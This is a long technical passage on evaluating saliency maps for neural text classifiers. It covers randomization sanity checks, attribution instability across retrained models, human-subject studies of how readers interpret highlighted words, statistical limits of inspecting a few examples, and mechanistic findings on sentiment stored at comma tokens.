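Researchers can also test saliency maps by keeping the text and changing the network, which avoids the deletion test's problem of texts with missing words. *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (Zafar, Donini and colleagues, 2021) reports two such tests. The first compared the maps of two classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. The second, adapted from a test that other researchers had developed for images, compared a trained classifier's maps with those of a copy whose final layers had random weights.

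### Destroying what the network learned

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) start with a trained image network and its saliency map for a picture. They replace the weights of the top layer, the one nearest the output, with random numbers and compute the map again. They repeat this one layer at a time, moving down the network, until no learned weights remain. A map that hardly changes cannot be explaining what the network learned. The output of an edge detector, a program that traces the outlines in a picture, can look like a convincing saliency map even though it doesn't depend on any network.

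The plain gradient passed the test. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values at each ReLU, failed because its maps stayed almost the same no matter how many layers had random weights.

In the gradient×input and integrated gradients maps of a photograph of a bird, the bird's outline was still visible after the researchers had randomized the weights in several blocks of layers, and the ranking of the pixels by absolute score stayed similar. But when they kept the signs of the scores, the rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as they randomized the top layers.

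Adebayo and colleagues did not test DeepLIFT, but Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) did in *When Explanations Lie*. They tested methods that replace the gradient with special backward rules, and only DeepLIFT passed on image networks. Several of the others, including a common form of LRP, pass only positive scores down from layer to layer, so after many layers the scores settle into nearly the same pattern whatever the top layer contributed. DeepLIFT prevents this by letting positive and negative contributions mix. When Sixt and colleagues removed the mixing, DeepLIFT's maps also stopped depending on the later layers.

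### Why the input shows through

Gradient×input multiplies each pixel's value by its derivative, so a black pixel, whose value is 0, scores 0 whatever the weights are. Integrated gradients with a black baseline also gives black pixels a score of 0. Maps of the same picture from two unrelated networks therefore both have zeros wherever the background is black.

Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note about*, made this objection to *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), an earlier paper by Adebayo and colleagues. Both critics had helped to invent integrated gradients. They pointed out that nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical picture of a handwritten digit are black, and that the earlier paper had compared absolute scores. If a share $z$ of the pixels scores zero in both maps, and the remaining scores are positive and unrelated, the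 rank correlation is about

$$\rho = \frac{3z}{3z + (1-z)^2}$$

For $z = 0.8$ this gives 0.98, although the two maps share only the background. When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation fell from nearly 1 to about 0.4. The remaining correlation came from the bright pixels, which tend to get large absolute scores in both maps. Multiplying the pictures by random numbers instead of gradients gave almost the same correlation, 0.424. When they kept the signs, the correlation was 0.

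Text has no black background, because no word has an embedding of zeros. Whether the input shows through depends on how the analyst combines the numbers within an embedding. Suppose the random weights turn the gradient into pure noise, with independent entries $g_{ij}$ that average 0 and have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ for every word. The signed sum $\sum_j x_{ij}\, g_{ij}$ is then as likely to be positive as negative, so each new set of random weights produces a different map. The norm behaves differently:

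$$\sqrt{\sum_j x_{ij}^2\, g_{ij}^2} \;\approx\; \sigma \sqrt{\sum_j x_{ij}^2}$$

With 768 numbers of similar size, the two sides usually differ by less than about 5%. A map of norms would therefore rank the words by embedding length, whatever the random weights were.

Signed sums seem to pass the randomization test on text. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, trained BERT on SST-2 and randomized its layers from the top down. They summed the integrated gradients scores over each token's embedding. The median similarity to the original map was close to zero, and the maps looked arbitrary as soon as the final classification layer had random weights. Leaving out the multiplication by the input made little difference, whereas on an image network it cut the similarity by almost half. They explain that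 positive and negative products cancel within an embedding. They used at most ten sentences, but the same argument should apply to gradient×input and DeepLIFT.

### Sixteen classifiers and their twins

Zafar and colleagues ran a larger study, training BERT, RoBERTa and a smaller version of each on four datasets: SST-2, IMDb, financial headlines labelled by sentiment, and short biographies labelled by profession. Each classifier averaged the encoder's output over all tokens and passed it through two new, randomly initialized layers. The researchers tuned at most the last two layers of the encoder, so any two versions of a classifier shared most of their weights.

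For each of the 16 combinations, the researchers trained a second classifier from different starting weights. The two versions gave the same label to between 88% and 98% of the test texts, and the researchers compared maps only where the labels matched. They took the top quarter of the words in each map and divided the number of words in both top quarters by the number in at least one. Identical selections score 100% on this measure, and random selections score about 14%.

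The study included integrated gradients but not DeepLIFT. The other methods were the plain gradient, SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input) and KernelSHAP (which estimates Shapley values from masked copies). The scores for the three gradient-based methods were L2 norms.

| Method | Overlap between two trained models | Overlap between a trained model and a copy with random final layers | Classifiers where the two figures are within 10 points |
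|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 68% | 69% | 14 of 16 |
| SmoothGrad | 67% | 64% | 12 of 16 |
| Integrated gradients | 56% | 50% | 7 of 16 |
| KernelSHAP | 65% | 29% | 0 of 16 |

An overlap of 56% means that two maps share about 72% of their top words. That is far above chance, but more than a quarter of the highlighted words still depend on the random starting weights. The 56% is also an average, and overlap varies widely between sentences. In an SST-2 sentence about "a deftly wrought suspense yarn", both BERT models predicted "positive". The first model's plain gradient ranked "substance", "rather" and "coloring" near the top, while the second model's ranked "heart", "suspense" and both pieces of "deftly" highly. The overlap was 20%, whereas in another sentence the two models had the same five top words.

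The gradient-based methods look worse in the second column of figures. With the plain gradient, a trained model's map was as similar to the map from a copy with random final layers as to the map from another trained model. Multiplying by the input can't explain this, because the plain gradient omits that step.

### What survived in the "untrained" models

Zafar and colleagues call the copies with random final layers "untrained", but they randomized only the layers on top of the encoder. The copies' accuracy on SST-2, where guessing would be right about half the time, suggests that they kept much of what the original models had learned. The copies of BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT scored 21%, 22% and 30%, and the copy of the smaller RoBERTa scored 80%. A classifier that is wrong 79% of the time can distinguish praise from criticism quite well but swaps the labels.

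The random layers therefore still received the encoder's information about sentiment, and in three of the four cases they happened to reverse it. Maps of norms can't show this reversal, so even a faithful method might produce similar maps. KernelSHAP keeps the sign, which may be why its maps changed so much more. Kokhlikyan and colleagues also kept the sign, and they saw a large change after randomizing only the top layer of BERT.

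Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) wrote *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* about image networks, but their argument fits this case well. They write the network as $f(x) = g(\phi(x))$, where $\phi$ is the lower layers, which keep their weights, and $g$ is the randomized layers above them. If $\phi$ doesn't respond to some part of the input, no choice of $g$ can make the output respond to it. A faithful map must give that part a score near zero both before and after randomization, so the two maps will look partly alike. They also prove that units with large values in $\phi$ are likely to dominate the output even when the weights above them are random.

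Zafar and colleagues also deleted words from the top of each ranking until the predicted label changed. For the BERT trained on SST-2, this took 38% of the words with the integrated gradients ranking and 61% with a random ranking. For the copy with random final layers, it took 43% and 49%, so integrated gradients still beat chance. The paper reports this as a failure, but a network with random layers also bases its output on some words more than others, and a faithful method should find them. The result is better evidence about the deletion test, because it shows that a map can do well on a network whose final layers have learned nothing useful.

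The study includes gradient×input only in the same deletion test. On BERT, gradient×input did slightly worse than a random ranking, with 62% against 61% on SST-2 and 60% against 58% on IMDb. The researchers then used only norms, so their figures for retrained models don't show how stable signed maps are.

### Noise passes the test

Passing the randomization test does not show that a map is faithful. A method could use the network's weights only to seed a random number generator, and then score the words at random. Any change to the weights would produce a completely different map, so the method would pass while explaining nothing. Failing the test does count against a map, provided the randomization changed what the output depends on.

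Binder and colleagues prove that uninformative noise gets nearly the best possible score on the randomization test when maps are compared using the usual measure of image similarity. This favours the gradient, which is noisy in deep ReLU networks. In their experiments, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did worse on the randomization test than the plain gradient, gradient×input and integrated gradients. The same methods did clearly better than those three when the researchers blurred the highest-scoring regions of the picture and measured the effect on the output. Binder and colleagues recommend using randomization only as a yes-or-no test and never to rank the methods that pass it.

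The result of a randomization test can also depend on the task. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, note that a handwritten digit is the only object in its picture, so even a random network's saliency map may highlight it. They added a second object, such as a rectangle, and trained one network to recognize the digit and another to recognize the added object. Guided backpropagation, which had failed the original test, highlighted the correct object for each network, and its maps clearly differed from those of a random network. It did as well as the plain gradient on these tasks. Yona and Greenfeld suspect that a carefully designed version of the test may be too easy to distinguish between methods.

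Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test. Their "smooth" version averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the input before comparing it, which removes much of the gradient's noise. Their "efficient" version compares no pairs of maps. It measures how disordered the scores are, using the entropy $\xi$ of their histogram, for the original map $e$ and for the map $\hat e$ of a fully randomized network:

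$$q = \frac{\xi(\hat e) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

A positive $q$ means that the map became more disordered after the network's learned weights were randomized. Smoothing hurt the gradient-based methods most. The efficient version ranked guided backpropagation above the plain gradient, reversing the original result. No method was best on every network, and in some settings random scores outranked SmoothGrad or ε-LRP. All ten methods passed the yes-or-no test because their maps changed at least somewhat under randomization.

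Researchers still use all three versions for images, with mixed success. *How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability* (2026) reports values at or near zero for Grad-CAM, a gradient-based method, regardless of the network's accuracy, and concludes that these measures are unsuited to Grad-CAM.

### Equally accurate models that use different words

The differences between retrained classifiers raise another issue, because both maps may be right. Suppose that "superb" and "moving" always occur together in the training reviews. Let $s$ and $m$ be 1 if the word is present and 0 if it is absent, and consider three classifiers:

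| Classifier | Logit | Score of "superb" | Score of "moving" | Logit with "superb" alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $4s - 2$ | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| B | $4m - 2$ | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| C | $2s + 2m - 2$ | 2 | 2 | 0 |

All three classifiers have a logit of 2 when both words are present and −2 when neither is, so they give identical outputs on reviews like those in the training data. Their maps differ because the classifiers use different words. Gradient×input, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT all give the scores in the table because the classifiers are linear. Each map is correct for its own classifier, and the last column shows that the classifiers do differ.

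Implementation invariance is the axiom that two networks whose outputs match on every input should get the same map. Zafar and colleagues present their comparison as a test of this axiom and call the two trained models "almost functionally equivalent", but the models only give the same label to most test texts, which is a much weaker condition. The plain gradient and integrated gradients satisfy the axiom, so if their maps differ, the two networks compute different functions. Zafar and colleagues suggest that the redundancy of reviews is one cause of the differences.

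In *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models*, Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues (2024) call models statistically equivalent if their accuracies don't differ significantly, and functionally equivalent only if they make the same prediction for any input. They trained CamemBERT, a French relative of BERT, with different random seeds to separate news from opinion articles. The models were similarly accurate, but their LRP maps varied. Bogaert and colleagues therefore propose showing the spread of each word's scores over many trained models. A simpler classifier, logistic regression on text features, gave the same map after every training run but was slightly less accurate.

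The maps vary more when there are more ways to solve the task. Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, trained 200 models for each task and compared equally accurate ones. In the simplest task, one class of ten-word sentences contained "John" and the other "James". The LRP maps were almost identical across models and highlighted only the name. The researchers then replaced "James" with random words, so that only the absence of "John" marked the second class. For that class, the average correlation between one model's map and the mean of the others fell to about 0.7.

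Even 0.7 is surprisingly high for sentences that contain no telling word. Words at the beginning and end of the sentence and around the replaced word had the highest average scores. Agreement between retrained models can therefore come from a bias that the models share or from a bias of the attribution method. *Explanation Bias is a Product* tries to separate these by training ten models with different seeds and counting the kinds of words and the positions that each method ranks first. A bias that appears in all ten models but with only one method probably comes from that method.

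On real texts, maps were more stable for telling astrophysics abstracts from number theory abstracts, a task with distinctive vocabulary, than for telling news from opinion. Loncour and colleagues caution that the texts also differed in length and language. Film reviews probably fall in between, because some words of praise are distinctive but a long review usually contains several.

Attributions depend on the type of model as well as the seed. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) finds that tree-based and linear models give systematically different attributions even when their predictions are identical. This held on all 24 datasets, with both LIME and Shapley-based scores.

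An analyst explaining why one particular classifier labelled a review as it did can ignore maps from retrained copies. But a claim that BERT relies on certain words when it is trained on IMDb needs maps from several training runs, because the model from one run may rely on "superb" and the model from the next on "moving".

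## What readers conclude from a few highlighted reviews

Most people who see a saliency map look at the highlighted words and decide whether they explain the label, without retraining the network or randomizing its weights. In the study that also produced the overlap table for BERT, Lu and colleagues tested how much people can learn from the highlighted words alone. They argue that people should ultimately decide how interpretable a map is.

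### Guessing the label from the top words

The researchers took 100 IMDb reviews that BERT had classified correctly and showed crowd workers only the 5, 10, 20, 30 or 40 words that a method ranked highest, with a dot in place of each hidden word. Workers chose "positive", "negative" or "I don't know". Five workers answered each task, and a review counted as recognized only if the correct label got more votes than any other answer. The study also covered news articles. It recruited 800 workers, 400 for correctly classified texts and 400 for misclassified ones.

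The table gives the percentage of reviews that workers recognized. The overall score is an average weighted toward the harder settings, which are mostly those with few words.

| Method | 5 words | 10 words | 20 words | 30 words | 40 words | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 74 | 81 | 87 | 80 | 87 | 82.3 |
| Plain gradient | 75 | 81 | 73 | 80 | 85 | 79.5 |
| DeepLIFT | 52 | 37 | 60 | 52 | 67 | 53.5 |
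| Gradient×input | 46 | 46 | 60 | 56 | 52 | 52.1 |
| Random words | 25 | 42 | 41 | 55 | 54 | 42.9 |
| LIME | 30 | 28 | 47 | 48 | 44 | 39.0 |

Random words can score below 50% even with only two labels, because a tie or a majority of "I don't know" answers counts as a failure. Lu and colleagues did not find gradient×input, DeepLIFT or LIME significantly better than random words.

Lu and colleagues suggest that integrated gradients did best because it satisfies two axioms, sensitivity and implementation invariance. But the plain gradient fails sensitivity and scored only 2.8 points lower than integrated gradients, so the axioms can't explain most of the gap between integrated gradients and gradient×input. The sign of the scores might explain it. On BERT, gradient×input often gave a planted token a large score with the wrong sign. If Lu and colleagues ranked words by signed scores, the workers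 may never have seen some of the most important ones.

The individual figures are noisy, each with a standard error of about 5 points. Gradient×input and DeepLIFT shared about 35 of their top 40 words, yet workers recognized 52 reviews with one and 67 with the other. With 10 words, gradient×input was ahead by 9. Differences of this size between two nearly identical methods mean little. Integrated gradients' 28-point lead over gradient×input with five words is much harder to attribute to chance.

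Seeing more words didn't always help workers label a review correctly. Lu and colleagues say that a review "flips" if workers label it correctly from fewer words but not from more. This happened to 28 of the 100 reviews with integrated gradients, 50 with DeepLIFT, 54 with gradient×input and 42 with random words. In one negative review, workers chose the right label from the top 5 and top 10 words, which included "problem" and "ruins", but not from the top 20, 30 or 40. Lu and colleagues suspect that "well" was one of the words that misled the workers. They note that with pictures, a person who recognizes a cat from a few pixels will almost always still recognize it when more appear.

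But a flip doesn't require a misleading word, because different workers saw the review at each setting and some made mistakes. If workers had an independent 82% chance of success at every setting, about 52% of the reviews would flip by luck. The real number for integrated gradients is lower because some reviews were easy at every setting. Workers recognized 52 reviews at all five settings with integrated gradients, compared with 13 with gradient×input.

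### Why a correct guess is not a test of faithfulness

The experiment measures whether the top words convey sentiment to people. A program that looked up every word in a sentiment dictionary, without running BERT, would probably do very well, because it would highlight words like "superb" and "dreadful" and workers would guess the label from them. A perfectly faithful map could fail completely if the classifier relied on the planted token "zeroa", because the map would highlight that token and workers would have to answer "I don't know".

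Integrated gradients doesn't use a dictionary of sentiment words, so any information about sentiment in its ranking must come from the network. Its score of 82.3 is evidence that it picks up something BERT has learned. But the words it ranks highest may not have decided the prediction, for instance in a review where BERT relied mainly on a rating such as "3 out of 10".

LIME has the opposite results. It did slightly worse than random words with the crowd, but had the best comprehensiveness and sufficiency for BERT on IMDb in the figures Lu and colleagues collected. Perhaps its top words affect BERT's output without meaning much to people. However, the two sets of results come from different groups, and LIME's maps vary a lot with its settings.

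Misclassified reviews are the most informative case, because the words that influenced the model's prediction should point to the wrong label. Lu and colleagues repeated the experiment with 100 IMDb reviews that BERT had misclassified. Averaged over the five settings, workers chose the true label for 33% of the reviews when the words were selected by integrated gradients or DeepLIFT, 34% with gradient×input and 39% with random words.

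A low figure could be a good sign here, because if a map highlights the words that led BERT to the wrong label, a worker who reads them should choose that label too, which the experiment counts as an error. But it could also mean that workers answered "I don't know", and the paper reports only the correct answers. Lu and colleagues conclude that saliency methods are effective for misclassified texts too, but to support this they would need to count how often the workers' answers matched BERT's output.

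### How data scientists choose between conflicting maps

Experts also rely on what looks right. Krishna and colleagues recruited 25 people with data science experience, 13 from universities and 12 from companies. The participants saw five pairs of attributions for a neural network that predicted whether COMPAS, a program used in criminal justice, would rate a defendant as likely to reoffend. The data were tabular, with seven features such as age and number of prior crimes, and a bar showed each feature's score. The researchers chose pairs that disagreed strongly. Participants who saw a disagreement said which explanation they would rely on, or that it depended, and explained why.

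The most common reason for choosing a method, at 33%, was that it was inherently better, because of its theory or its recency. Another 32% of the reasons were that one explanation fitted the participant's intuition better, and 23% were that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. When a disagreement involved KernelSHAP, participants chose it 66.7% of the time. They chose gradient×input only 7.0% of the time. The study did not include DeepLIFT.

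A method's publication date is not evidence about a particular network. Its theory is a better reason to choose it. Completeness, for example, holds for every network, but two complete methods can still divide the same total differently. People who choose by intuition favor the map they find most plausible. One participant objected that it "seems unlikely that all features contributed to a positive classification", but a network can use all seven. People who reject surprising maps may reject those that show the network using a shortcut.

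Krishna and colleagues also asked participants how they deal with disagreements between methods in their own work. Of the 14 who had encountered them, half used personal rules of thumb, such as picking a favourite method or the one easiest to implement. Five described no clear way of deciding, and the other two proposed measuring how well each explanation matched the model. The study was small, but its 25 participants knew the methods, and 20 had used them before.

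### Misreading the highlights

People can also misread a map that is entirely faithful. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, showed 50 crowd workers 150 sentences from online reviews, with each word highlighted in a shade of red. They told the workers that the shades showed how important each word was to a sentiment classifier. The workers then rated one word in each sentence from 1 to 7 for its importance to the classifier. The shades were actually random and different for every worker, so they had no connection with a word's length or meaning, and any effect of those properties on the ratings had to come from the readers.

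The colour had by far the strongest effect on the 7,500 ratings, as it should. But longer words also got higher ratings, up to about eight characters, beyond which the ratings fell. The researchers attribute the rise to the larger coloured area of longer words. Words in short sentences got higher ratings than words in long ones, and strongly positive or negative words got higher ratings than neutral ones with the same colour. The last effect is a particular problem for sentiment maps, because it means readers partly rate how important a word seems to them instead of how much it affected the model's prediction. One worker gave a highlighted full stop a 3 because it was unclear why punctuation would be important.

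Schuff and colleagues repeated the study with 25 German speakers, who saw sentences from a supposed fact-checking system, and with 60 English speakers, who saw real integrated gradients scores from a sentiment model. Word length affected the ratings in all three studies. The effect of sentiment did not reappear in the integrated gradients study, so it is less certain.

In the third study, bar charts above the words removed the effect of word length, since every word gets a bar of the same width. Automatically correcting the colours removed the tendency for ratings to drift during the session, but it introduced a new distortion related to word length. Neither change removed most of the other effects.

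The colours of neighbouring words also affect how important a word seems. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, used the same rating task with 150 sentences from Wikipedia. Of their 100 participants, 64 saw random scores and 36 saw SHAP scores, which are based on Shapley values. With random scores, a word with a medium shade seemed more important if the word to its left was darker and the two formed a common phrase, as "York" might after a dark "New". If the neighbours were unrelated, a dark neighbour made the word seem less important.

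These effects are small compared with the effect of the word's own colour. In the experiment with random scores, the test statistic for colour was 581, while none of the neighbour effects exceeded 1.5. The pattern also changed with SHAP scores, where the effects within a phrase came from the word to the right. Jacovi and colleagues describe their result as proof that such effects exist in one plausible setting. The effects are still a problem for "not good", where the question is how to divide the credit between two adjacent words. Readers who treat the phrase as a unit may not notice whether a map gives "good" a score of 0 or −1.

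### Six sentences from a Stanford course

Analysts often check a classifier by writing a few test sentences and inspecting the maps. Potts (2022) does this in a notebook for a Stanford course on language understanding, where he applies integrated gradients to a version of RoBERTa trained to classify the sentiment of tweets. He uses three pairs of sentences. The first pair is "They said it would be great, and they were right" and the same sentence ending in "wrong". The second pair starts with "They were right" or "They were wrong" and puts the praise afterwards. The third repeats the first pair with "stellar" instead of "great" and "correct" or "incorrect" as the last word.

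In Stanford's *Analysis Methods for NLU, Part 3* (2023), a lecture based on the notebook, Potts goes through the resulting maps. "Great" has a strong score in positive sentences, as does "wrong" in negative ones. In one map, "said" scores higher than "great", which he takes as a sign that the model has learned how a reporting verb modifies the praise that follows. The model mislabels one of the six sentences, which he guesses happened "for some incidental reason". He calls the maps "a reassuring picture" of a model that does something systematic.

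The pairs are well designed. Each changes very little besides the word that decides the label, so the model's predictions are informative even without a map. The interpretation of the colours is weaker, because it is hard to think of a set of maps that would have led to the opposite conclusion. A map counts as evidence that the model works systematically when the prediction is right, and as evidence that it nearly did when the prediction is wrong.

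The map doesn't test whether "said" weakens the praise after it. A high score for "said" could mean only that the model associates the word with negative tweets. If the verb does weaken the praise, adding "They said" to "It was great" should lower the positive logit by more than adding it to a neutral sentence does. An analyst could test this with many adjectives and verbs.

The display can also mislead readers because the notebook's code subtracts the sentence's average score from every word's score before plotting. Suppose three words score 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1 in favour of the label. After the subtraction they have 0.5, −0.2 and −0.3, so the colours show the second and third words as evidence against the label. The displayed scores also add up to zero, which hides the total that completeness guarantees.

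### Five reviews out of five

Suppose an analyst draws reviews at random, makes a saliency map of each and finds the same pattern every time. How common could exceptions still be? If a share $u$ of all reviews are exceptions, the chance of seeing none in $n$ random reviews is $(1-u)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $u$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-u)^n = 0.05, \qquad u = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

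For five reviews, $u$ is 45%. If the pattern failed in 45% of all reviews, five random ones would still all show it about one time in twenty. A single exception raises the bound considerably.

| Random reviews checked | Upper bound with no exceptions | Upper bound with one exception |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 66% |
| 10 | 26% | 39% |
| 20 | 14% | 22% |
| 100 | 3% | 5% |

Medical researchers face the same problem when nobody in a trial has a side effect. For samples of more than 30, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the "rule of three", which puts the 95% upper bound on the side effect's rate at $3/n$. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* points out that smaller trials or other confidence levels need a more flexible formula. At 99% confidence, the bound for five reviews without an exception rises to 60%.

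*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* also advises asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects. Thoroughness matters just as much with saliency maps, because an analyst who searches each map for reassuring words can overlook an exception, especially if they haven't decided beforehand what would count as one.

The bounds apply only to the set of reviews the analyst sampled from, and only to the classifier and method used. They don't apply to Potts's six sentences, because he wrote them himself. If six randomly drawn sentences had included one error, the true error rate could still be as high as 58%.

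### Picking the striking examples

Papers and talks usually show examples that someone selected because they were clear or interesting, which removes even the weak guarantee of 45%. Suppose a pattern appears in only 10% of a classifier's maps. Five random maps would all show it about once in 100,000 tries. But an analyst who looks through 100 maps has a 98% chance of finding at least five that show it, and if the analyst presents only those five, the audience sees the same result as if five random maps had all shown the pattern.

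Choosing the method after seeing the results has a similar effect. If a pattern has a one-half probability of appearing in each map, it will appear in all five maps for a fixed set of reviews about 3% of the time. An analyst who tries ten combinations of attribution method, baseline and rule for combining embedding numbers has a 27% chance that at least one will show the pattern in all five maps, if the combinations are independent. In practice they are related, so the real figure would be lower, but readers who see only the successful combination can't correct for the other nine.

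Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, warn that inspecting pictures invites cherry-picking, intentional or not, and that researchers can see in them what they already believe. They recommend being more sceptical the more intuitive a picture feels, and showing where an example lies in the distribution of all examples. They also want experiments on whether maps help people at all. In one study they cite, saliency maps did not help people predict a network's answers, and in another they helped only slightly.

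### What one example can establish

A single example is enough to show that two methods disagree, as the maps of the "eastwood" sentence do. It can also refute a universal claim. One review with different top words disproves the claim that gradient×input and integrated gradients always rank the same word first, however the analyst found that review. An example can also suggest a hypothesis that people might not have thought of without looking at a map, such as Potts's idea about reporting verbs.

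A few highlighted reviews can't show how often a pattern occurs or which of two conflicting maps is right. They also can't refute a universal claim about the model, because the maps may be wrong. If a map gives no weight to an actor's name, the classifier may still depend on it. Editing the text can refute a universal claim. For example, if replacing one name and nothing else changes the logit, the claim that the classifier always ignores names is false.

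Many conclusions that people draw from maps are too vague for any example to refute. Leavitt and Morcos show how to strengthen a hypothesis in four steps, using the role of single neurons as their example. For negation, the steps could look like this:

- **Very weak:** The classifier understands negation. No particular result would contradict this.
- **Weak:** If the classifier understands negation, some maps will highlight "not". This is testable, but a few such maps would turn up for almost any classifier.
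- **Average:** Removing "not" from a phrase such as "not good" raises the positive logit. This names an intervention and predicts its result.
- **Strong:** Removing "not" raises the positive logit more when the word comes before praise than when it comes before a neutral word. If the classifier merely treats "not" as a negative word, the rise will be about the same in both places.

The strong version includes a rival explanation and the result that would favour it. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) sets a similar standard for using interpretability to debug models. A falsifiable claim needs a stable causal unit, predictable effects of an intervention and clear criteria for success or failure, none of which a highlighted review provides on its own.

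### A procedure for checking a pattern

Suppose an analyst has seen a few integrated gradients maps of positive reviews and believes that the top word usually drives the prediction. The following steps would test this:

1. **State the hypothesis and define an exception.** For example, replacing the top word lowers the positive logit by more than replacing a random word of the same part of speech from the same review. A review where this fails is an exception, and the analyst predicts that fewer than 10% of reviews are exceptions.
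2. **Fix the method and baseline.** The analyst also decides in advance which output to explain and whether to use signed sums or norms. Otherwise, it is too easy to keep adjusting the settings until the maps fit.
3. **Sample at random.** The analyst draws 100 reviews from those that the claim covers, leaving out the ones that suggested it.
4. **Edit the words.** The analyst replaces each word with several alternatives that fit the sentence, and averages the changes in the logit. Replacement avoids the gaps that deletion leaves.
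5. **Count, and report every case.** With 100 reviews, four exceptions or fewer would support the prediction at the 95% level. Five would not, because the upper bound would then be just above 10%.

For a claim about what BERT learns from IMDb in general, the analyst has to repeat steps 3 to 5 on retrained classifiers.

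## Sentiment stored at commas: what word scores leave out

Even a pattern that holds up when an analyst edits the words concerns only a classifier's input and output. A saliency map doesn't show the steps in between. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues studied those steps in two families of language models, GPT-2 and Pythia, in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023). They found that the models gather information about sentiment at tokens that express no sentiment themselves, such as commas.

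### Finding a direction and removing it

A transformer keeps a vector for each token and adds to it at every layer. Tigges and colleagues looked for a single direction in these vectors that tracks sentiment. They generated short reviews of the form "I thought this movie was ADJECTIVE, I VERBed it", in which the adjective and the verb were both positive or both negative. They used five methods to get a direction. The simplest subtracts the average vector at the negative adjectives from the average at the positive ones. Another, distributed alignment search, trains a direction so that swapping two reviews' values along it also swaps the model's answers. In the first layer of GPT-2, the five directions had cosine similarities of 0.73 to 0.99 with one another, where 1 means the same direction, and at most 0.02 with a random direction.

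The trained direction also affected predictions on real text. For 460 pairs of phrases from SST, swapping the values along this direction in one layer of Pythia-1.4b flipped the prediction 53.5% of the time.

If $h$ is a token's vector and $u$ is the sentiment direction, scaled to length 1, the simplest way to remove the direction is

$$h \;\to\; h - (h \cdot u)\, u$$

which leaves everything at right angles to $u$ unchanged. The researchers removed the direction from Pythia-2.8b while it classified SST sentences, with no sentiment training beyond its general training on text. They used only sentences that contained a comma and that the model had labelled correctly, so its accuracy started at 100%.

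| What the researchers removed | Fall in logit difference | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment direction, at every token | 71% | 62% |
| Sentiment direction, at commas only | 18% | 82% |
| Whole comma vectors, replaced by the average comma | 17% | 81% |
| Random directions, at every token | under 1% | over 99% |

The paper's abstract gives the same losses as shares of the accuracy above chance. Guessing would be right half the time, so a fall of 38 points is 76% of the 50 points above chance, and a fall of 18 points is 36%. The commas account for nearly half of the total loss in accuracy (18 of 38 points) but only about a quarter of the loss in logit difference (18 of 71). Neither fraction is a strict share, because removing sentiment from the commas leaves it at the other tokens, which may partly make up for the loss.

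The model started at 100% accuracy, which could only fall, but removing random directions barely lowered it. Replacing a comma's whole vector had about the same effect as removing the sentiment direction alone, so sentiment seems to be most of what the commas contributed to this task.

### How a comma comes to hold sentiment

An attention head, which is part of a layer, copies information from some tokens into the vectors of others. In GPT-2 and Pythia, a token can receive information only from itself and earlier tokens. In a review that begins "The plot is dull, and", a head can therefore add the negative sentiment of "dull" to the comma's vector. At the end of the prompt, another head can copy information from the comma as well as from "dull".

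Tigges and colleagues traced the route sentiment takes through nine attention heads of GPT-2. They used generated reviews that end with "Conclusion: This movie is", and the model has to supply the next word. Some of the heads copy sentiment from the adjective and the verb to the last "movie". Later heads draw on that "movie" and also directly on the adjective and the verb.

Pythia-2.8b relied more on such intermediate tokens in stories where one person loves parties, another hates them and both receive an invitation. The model has to predict whether one of them feels excited or nervous. The researchers replaced the internal values at phrases such as "John hates parties," with values from the opposite phrase. They held the attention weights fixed because the model could otherwise have stopped attending to the commas. Replacing the values at the words before the commas lowered the logit difference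 by 38%, replacing only those at the commas lowered it by 37%, and replacing both lowered it by 75%.

The intermediate tokens mattered more when the answer was further away. In a version with full stops, changing the full stop had 0.29 times the effect of changing the phrase before it. Inserting 22 irrelevant tokens after each phrase raised this to 1.15 times.

Tigges and colleagues concentrated on attention heads rather than the other layers, and the circuits they describe account for only part of the models' performance. The largest model they studied had 2.8 billion parameters, so the results don't establish how heavily larger models rely on commas.

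### Four networks and two maps

A saliency map can credit "dull" correctly without showing the comma's role. Let $d$ be 1 if a review contains "dull", and let $p$ be 1 if the next token is a comma. The table compares four small networks on a review where both equal 1. The scores come from integrated gradients with a zero baseline, and the last column gives the rise in the logit after erasing all the network's activations at the comma's position.

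| Network | Logit | Score of "dull" | Score of comma | Rise after erasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "dull" acts directly | $-3d$ | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| B: "dull" acts partly through the next token | $-d - 2d$ | −3 | 0 | 2 |
| C: as in B, but only if that token is a comma | $-d - 2dp$ | −2 | −1 | 2 |
| D: "dull" and the comma act separately | $-2d - p$ | −2 | −1 | 1 |

Networks A and B have the same output for every text, so any method that satisfies implementation invariance must give them the same map. The map is right, because deleting "dull" raises the logit by 3 in both networks. But two-thirds of this effect passes through the comma's position in B, and none of it does in A. You have to intervene inside the network to detect this difference, as Tigges and colleagues did.

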